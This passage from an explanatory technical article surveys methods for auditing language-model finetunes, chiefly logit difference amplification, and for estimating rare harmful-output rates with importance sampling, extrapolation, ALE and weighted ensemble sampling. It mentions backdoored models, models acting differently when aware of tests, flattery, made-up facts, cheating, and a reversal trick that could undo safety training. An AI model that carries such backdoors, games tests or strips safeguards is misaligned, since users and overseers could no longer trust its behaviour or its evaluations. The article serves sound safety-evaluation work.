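Goodfire's cases already pass some of these tests. The model trained on bad advice and the model trained with a backdoor both showed the behaviour without amplification, so LDA exaggerated an existing tendency in those cases. The reinforcement learning result looks more like a correct extrapolation, since compliance appeared in later checkpoints. A very weak tendency may already have existed, though, because finding no compliance in 50,000 attempts only shows that the rate was probably below about 1 in 17,000.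 The bluntness of the amplified Sonnet 4.5 could be an exaggerated tendency or an extrapolation, because Anthropic didn't report how often the ordinary model was that blunt.

#### Comparison models and random changes

The third test needs a well-matched comparison model, which in the medical example would be the same Llama model finetuned for the same number of steps on good advice only. Testers should amplify both finetunes until they are equally far from their ordinary versions in KL divergence, instead of using the same α for both. If both then give harmful marriage advice equally often, the bad training data isn't the cause.

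*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* shows why the strength of the intervention matters in such a comparison. It tested a different auditing method on pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Finetuning 3% to 25% of a model's parameters separated models with the behaviour from those without it, but finetuning too large a share did not. LDA could fail in the same way if a high α brings out bad behaviour in any model.

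Anthropic's experiments on activations illustrate the fourth test. The researchers altered directions related to test awareness and, as a control, altered ten randomly chosen features by the same amount. The random changes reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions, so damage from the intervention alone is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also used a classifier to exclude garbled responses. The system card doesn't describe an equivalent random control for LDA. Shuffling the logit differences among tokens of similar probability would provide one, because it would keep the sizes of the differences but remove their connection to what the model learned.

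Excluding garbled responses is necessary but could hide how many responses amplification ruins. If it ruins 90% of responses and 10% of the rest are harmful, only 1% of all responses are both readable and harmful. Researchers should report the share they exclude as well as the rate of harmful responses among those that remain.

#### Returning control to the ordinary model

An easier test is to amplify only the first few tokens and let the ordinary model write the rest. If it continues the harmful behaviour, damage is a poor explanation for the continuation, because the ordinary model is intact. However, the ordinary model may never produce such an opening itself, and the experiments on refusals showed that even a base model will usually continue a refusal once it is given the opening.

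Testers can therefore check the opening separately by looking up each token's probability under the ordinary model. If every token is reasonably likely, they can sample more responses from that point and see how often the behaviour follows. But a single token with a probability of one in a billion would suggest that amplification made the model write something it otherwise wouldn't.

### Signals that are too faint to amplify

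LDA works only if, as α increases, the behaviour appears before the text becomes incoherent. In the previous section's example, finetuning raised the probability of "cake" from one in a million to about 19 in a million. Raising it to 1% would take an α of about 2.1, before rescaling. At that α, a chance difference of 2 between the models' log-probabilities for an irrelevant token would multiply its weight by about 70. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, a few such errors could easily make irrelevant tokens more likely than "cake".

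A plausibility threshold, the usual remedy for incoherent text, would remove the irrelevant tokens, but it would also remove "cake", because its probability of 19 in a million is far below a tenth of the top token's. LogitTilt's fixed minimum has the same drawback. These filters keep amplified text close to what the ordinary model might write, but they also hide signals that finetuning left only in very unlikely tokens.

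Better prompts can sometimes solve the problem. "Cake" is much more likely in a conversation about food, so a mild α might be enough there. When testers don't know which subject to try, counting the differences directly, as Diff Mining does, is probably a better way to find a single favoured word. LDA is better suited to behaviour like the harmful marriage advice, where no single word reveals the problem but many small changes in probability add up over a whole answer.

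## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Amplification can bring out a failure that ordinary testing misses, but developers also need to know how often users will see it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a rate of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

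### The cost of counting failures

The obvious method is to sample many responses, judge each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of responses. With k failures, the typical relative error in the estimated rate is about 1 ÷ √k, which is 32% for 10 failures and 10% for 100. If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, seeing 10 failures takes about a million responses, and seeing 100 takes about ten million.

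A smaller sample will probably contain no failures. If none of 1,000 responses fails, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Large developers can count failures in many more conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had a new model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models. Even with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, they estimated that they could not detect a new kind of misbehaviour if its rate was below about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error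 was for a form of cheating that was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently because the test environment differed from the real one.

Amplification can change which of two failures is more common, so testers can't use the amplified rate as an estimate of the real one. In Goodfire's tests of LDA, harmful marriage advice was half as common as the backdoored model's phrase before amplification but more common after it. Testers need a way to convert amplified rates into real ones.

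### Reweighting amplified samples

Importance sampling does this by giving each sampled failure a weight. The tester samples from a second model, the proposal, that fails more often than the target model. Each failure then counts for less than one, according to how much more likely the proposal was to write it:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ number of samples) × sum over failures of (target probability ÷ proposal probability)

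Suppose the target writes one particular failing response with probability 0.001, and the proposal writes it with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 200 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, so the weights sum to about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of about 0.001. The typical error is about 6% of that rate. Sampling directly from the target would take about 250,000 responses to be as precise.

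The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the target can. But a single estimate can be far off if the weights vary a lot, and small differences in token probability multiply over the length of a response. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token response 5% less likely than the target does, the response's weight is about 28,500.

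Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence. For rare events, according to *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), the relevant divergence is that of the target's failures from the proposal's responses. With direct sampling, this divergence is the logarithm of 1 ÷ the failure rate, so the rule gives 1,000 samples for a rate of 0.001. With the proposal in the example, it gives 5. Estimates start to become usable at roughly these sample sizes, and a precise estimate takes more samples.

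#### Tests on safety-trained models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open chat models, using less safe versions of the models as proposals. They first showed that rare failures are widespread. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled responses was harmful.

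Importance sampling matched the failure rates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on questions likely to make a model flatter the user or make up facts, and the reduction in samples was larger where those failures were rarer.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference rates came from 10,000 direct samples, in which a 1-in-10,000 failure appears once on average. The comparison also left out requests for which the direct sample contained no failures. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful.

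Liu and colleagues got worse results when they retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. For three kinds of harmful request, with direct rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the estimates were off by an average of 31%, 44% and 129%. But their proposal produced failures in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples, so it barely amplified them, if at all. The retest mostly shows that the method depends on finding a good proposal.

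### Extending a line from where failures are common

In May 2026, one of LDA's inventors and a colleague introduced logit path extrapolation, which estimates a rare failure's rate from the trend in its rate under amplification. It needs a less safe variant of the model, which developers often have. The method mixes the two models' scores:

new scores = original scores + α × (variant scores − original scores)

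The method gives the original model at α = 0 and the variant at α = 1. Unlike LDA, it only interpolates between the two models.

In experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate rose in a nearly straight line with α as long as the rate was below about 50%. A tester can therefore measure the rate at values of α where failures are common and extend the line back to α = 0, which is the original model. For example, if the model fails 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.4, each decrease of 0.2 divides the rate by ten, so the estimated rate at α = 0 is 1 in 10,000.

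The full procedure has three steps.

1. Start near the original model and increase α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 responses each time, until at least half of them fail.
2. Go back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 responses at each step, until none fail.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates from step 2 and extend it to α = 0.

The test used Qwen 3 4B and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. The researchers kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, then split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the requests the model had complied with above those it had not. Logit path extrapolation ranked them as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses.

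This is a large saving, but the test measured only ranking, so estimates that were all ten times too high would have got the same score. Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling. However, the importance sampling in this comparison used the less safe variant as its proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues had searched for one that would give stable weights.

The straight line is only an observation, since the linear log-odds of pairs of tokens don't guarantee it.

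### Estimating the rate from one amplified batch

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which Reichherzer and colleagues published in October 2026, also extends a line but needs judged responses at only one value of α. It is designed for failures that safety finetuning has made rare. Since the finetuning suppressed the failure, reversing its effect on the scores should bring the failure back:

new scores = base scores + α × (base scores − finetuned scores)

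Here α = −1 gives the finetuned model and α = 0 gives the model before that finetuning. Positive values move further away from the finetuned model, until the failure is common. The goal is to estimate the failure rates of both models, which also shows whether the finetuning helped.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of Python that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. The finetuning taught the model to use a safer function. Both before and after finetuning, 2,000 responses typically contain no failures, and confirming that finetuning had made failures rarer took a few hundred thousand responses.

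#### Choosing the strength without judging responses

The right α differs between finetunes. If α is too low, too few failures occur to count, and if it is too high, the failure rate starts to level off and the line is no longer straight. Finding the right value by counting failures would require judging many responses.

ALE instead uses KL divergence from the base model, which it can calculate from any response's token probabilities without knowing whether the response is a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six finetunes of the same model on the same task. The finetunes' failure rates followed very different curves when plotted against α, but nearly the same curve when plotted against KL divergence, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of rates. KL divergence can therefore be a common scale for finetunes whose values of α aren't comparable.

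If amplification changed only whether a response fails, then once every response failed, the KL divergence would equal the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ the base model's failure rate, which is 11.5 nats for a rate of 1 in 100,000. But amplification also changes which failing responses the model writes, so the KL divergence doesn't give a reliable estimate of the rate, and ALE uses it only to predict the shape of the curve. ALE samples 128 responses at each of a range of strengths, without judging whether they fail, and picks the highest strength α on the part of the curve predicted to be straight. In the Python example, it picked α = 4.5, at which 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

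#### Getting the slope from the failures themselves

Drawing a line usually takes measurements at two or more points, but ALE calculates the slope from a single batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so its percentage growth is an average of theirs, with more probable responses counting for more. Suppose there are two failing responses, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, whose log-probabilities rise by 2 and 4 per unit of α. The slope of the log failure rate is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. Sampling does the weighting automatically, because more probable failures come up more often. The tester can therefore take a plain average over the sampled failures:

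slope = average over failures of the sum over tokens of (token's difference − average difference at that position)

A token's difference is its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the finetuned model. The average difference is taken over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its amplified probability. This average must be subtracted because probabilities must sum to one, so a token gains probability only if its difference is above average.

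The estimate for either real model is then

estimated rate = amplified rate × exp(−slope × distance in α)

In the Python example, the distance is 4.5 to the base model and 5.5 to the finetuned model. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimates by factors of 2.5 and 3 respectively, so the slope has to be fairly accurate. As a check, ALE also reweights the same failures by importance sampling.

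#### Accuracy and misses

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates, 29 for single expressions like the one above and 12 for whole functions. They compared the estimates with direct counts that contained at least five failures each. 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 judged responses, plus the unjudged ones. The researchers also fitted a line across four strengths, as in logit path extrapolation, using the same total number of judged responses. The typical error of that method was a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

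Two of the misses were for single expressions. The other two were for functions, where one estimate was about eight times too low and the other five times too high. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses fail, which excluded one further pair of models. Without that rule, its estimates for the pair would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after they had the direct counts for this pair, so 37 out of 43 may be a fairer summary. All the tests used versions of one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, conditions very different from those of an agent that works for hours.

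Anyone who has both models could use the same reversal to undo safety training. Reichherzer and colleagues reply that such a person already has the less safe model.

### Failures that amplification misses

Reweighting and extrapolation both estimate rates only from the failures that appear in the amplified sample. Suppose a coding model uses an unsafe function in one response per million and omits an error check in one per 100,000, for a total failure rate of 11 per million. Amplification raises the unsafe function to 10% of responses but doesn't change how often the model omits the error check.

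A batch of 1,000 amplified responses will contain about 100 unsafe functions and, 99% of the time, no missing checks. Reweighting such a batch gives an estimate of 1 per million, which is 11 times too low. The other 1% of batches contain a missing check, which has a weight of 1 because it is equally likely under both models. It raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 91 times too high. The estimates average to the correct rate over many batches, although each one is far from it.

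Extrapolation doesn't solve this problem. The slope describes only the unsafe function, so if that function's log rate follows a straight line, extrapolation gives the same wrong estimate of 1 per million.

If the real rates are swapped, so that the unsafe function is the more common failure, reweighting gives 10 per million, close to the true 11, whatever the shape of the curve. Extrapolation gives the same answer only if the curve is a straight line. Reweighting is therefore the better choice when amplification reproduces the kinds of failure that make up most of the real rate. The rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis is consistent with this, giving about 20 samples for the swapped rates and 32,000 for the original ones.

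One of the ALE tests resembles this example. In the direct counts for the two most heavily finetuned versions of the model, every failure loaded YAML files (a common data format) with a safe function but didn't handle an error. The finetuning had taught the model to use that safe function, so reversing the finetuning should mainly bring back the unsafe one, which none of these failures used.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows some of their results for whole functions. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect estimate.

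| Task and model | Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, later checkpoint | 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| YAML loading, step 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| YAML loading, step 9 | 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption setup, earlier checkpoint | 1 in 260 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Search patterns from users, later checkpoint | 1 in 5,200 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
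| Encryption key size, earlier checkpoint | 1 in 140 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting was more accurate when coverage was high, as expected, but extrapolation did better when coverage was low. Extrapolation was sometimes surprisingly accurate, probably because real failures take many forms. As α falls, some forms replace others, and the total can keep falling at about the same pace even though the original forms have almost disappeared. This isn't guaranteed, and in the third row both estimates were far too low.

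Testers can't check coverage when they need it most, because measuring it requires the direct count they are trying to avoid. The weights don't reveal the problem either. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proposal that concentrates on one side of the set of possible failures. Most batches contain nothing from the other side, so their weights look even and the estimate seems more reliable than it is. A large gap between the extrapolated and reweighted estimates is still a useful warning, but agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

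#### Sampling only the original model

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of a poor proposal by leaving the model's predictions unchanged. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal state, and later by how harmful the text looks. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, copying rare but promising openings and discarding some of the common ones. Each response has a weight, which the method adjusts so that every group keeps its original share of the total probability.

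A small story-writing model produced toxic text in about one in 80,000 responses to one prompt. The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling to estimate this rate with the same precision. This is a modest improvement, and individual estimates still varied by more than the rate itself.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues sampled stories that met a strict standard of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate the rate under a looser one. The looser standard raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Reweighted samples from their version of Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate of only 12.1, because the distribution they were drawn from favored the most toxic stories. Weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates between 28.5 and 33.0.

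### From one prompt to many

Most of these methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt, and a small change in wording can greatly change that rate. Angell and colleagues generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response about once in 8 million attempts, but 28% of the time for one of the paraphrases.

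An accurate rate for one prompt therefore says little about what users will see, but rates for many prompts can be combined. The chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above some threshold is

1 − (share of prompts at or below the threshold)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated such shares from 30% of their paraphrased requests, and the resulting predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so paraphrases of the same question probably ended up in both groups. Predicting failures on subjects that the test prompts don't cover would be considerably harder.
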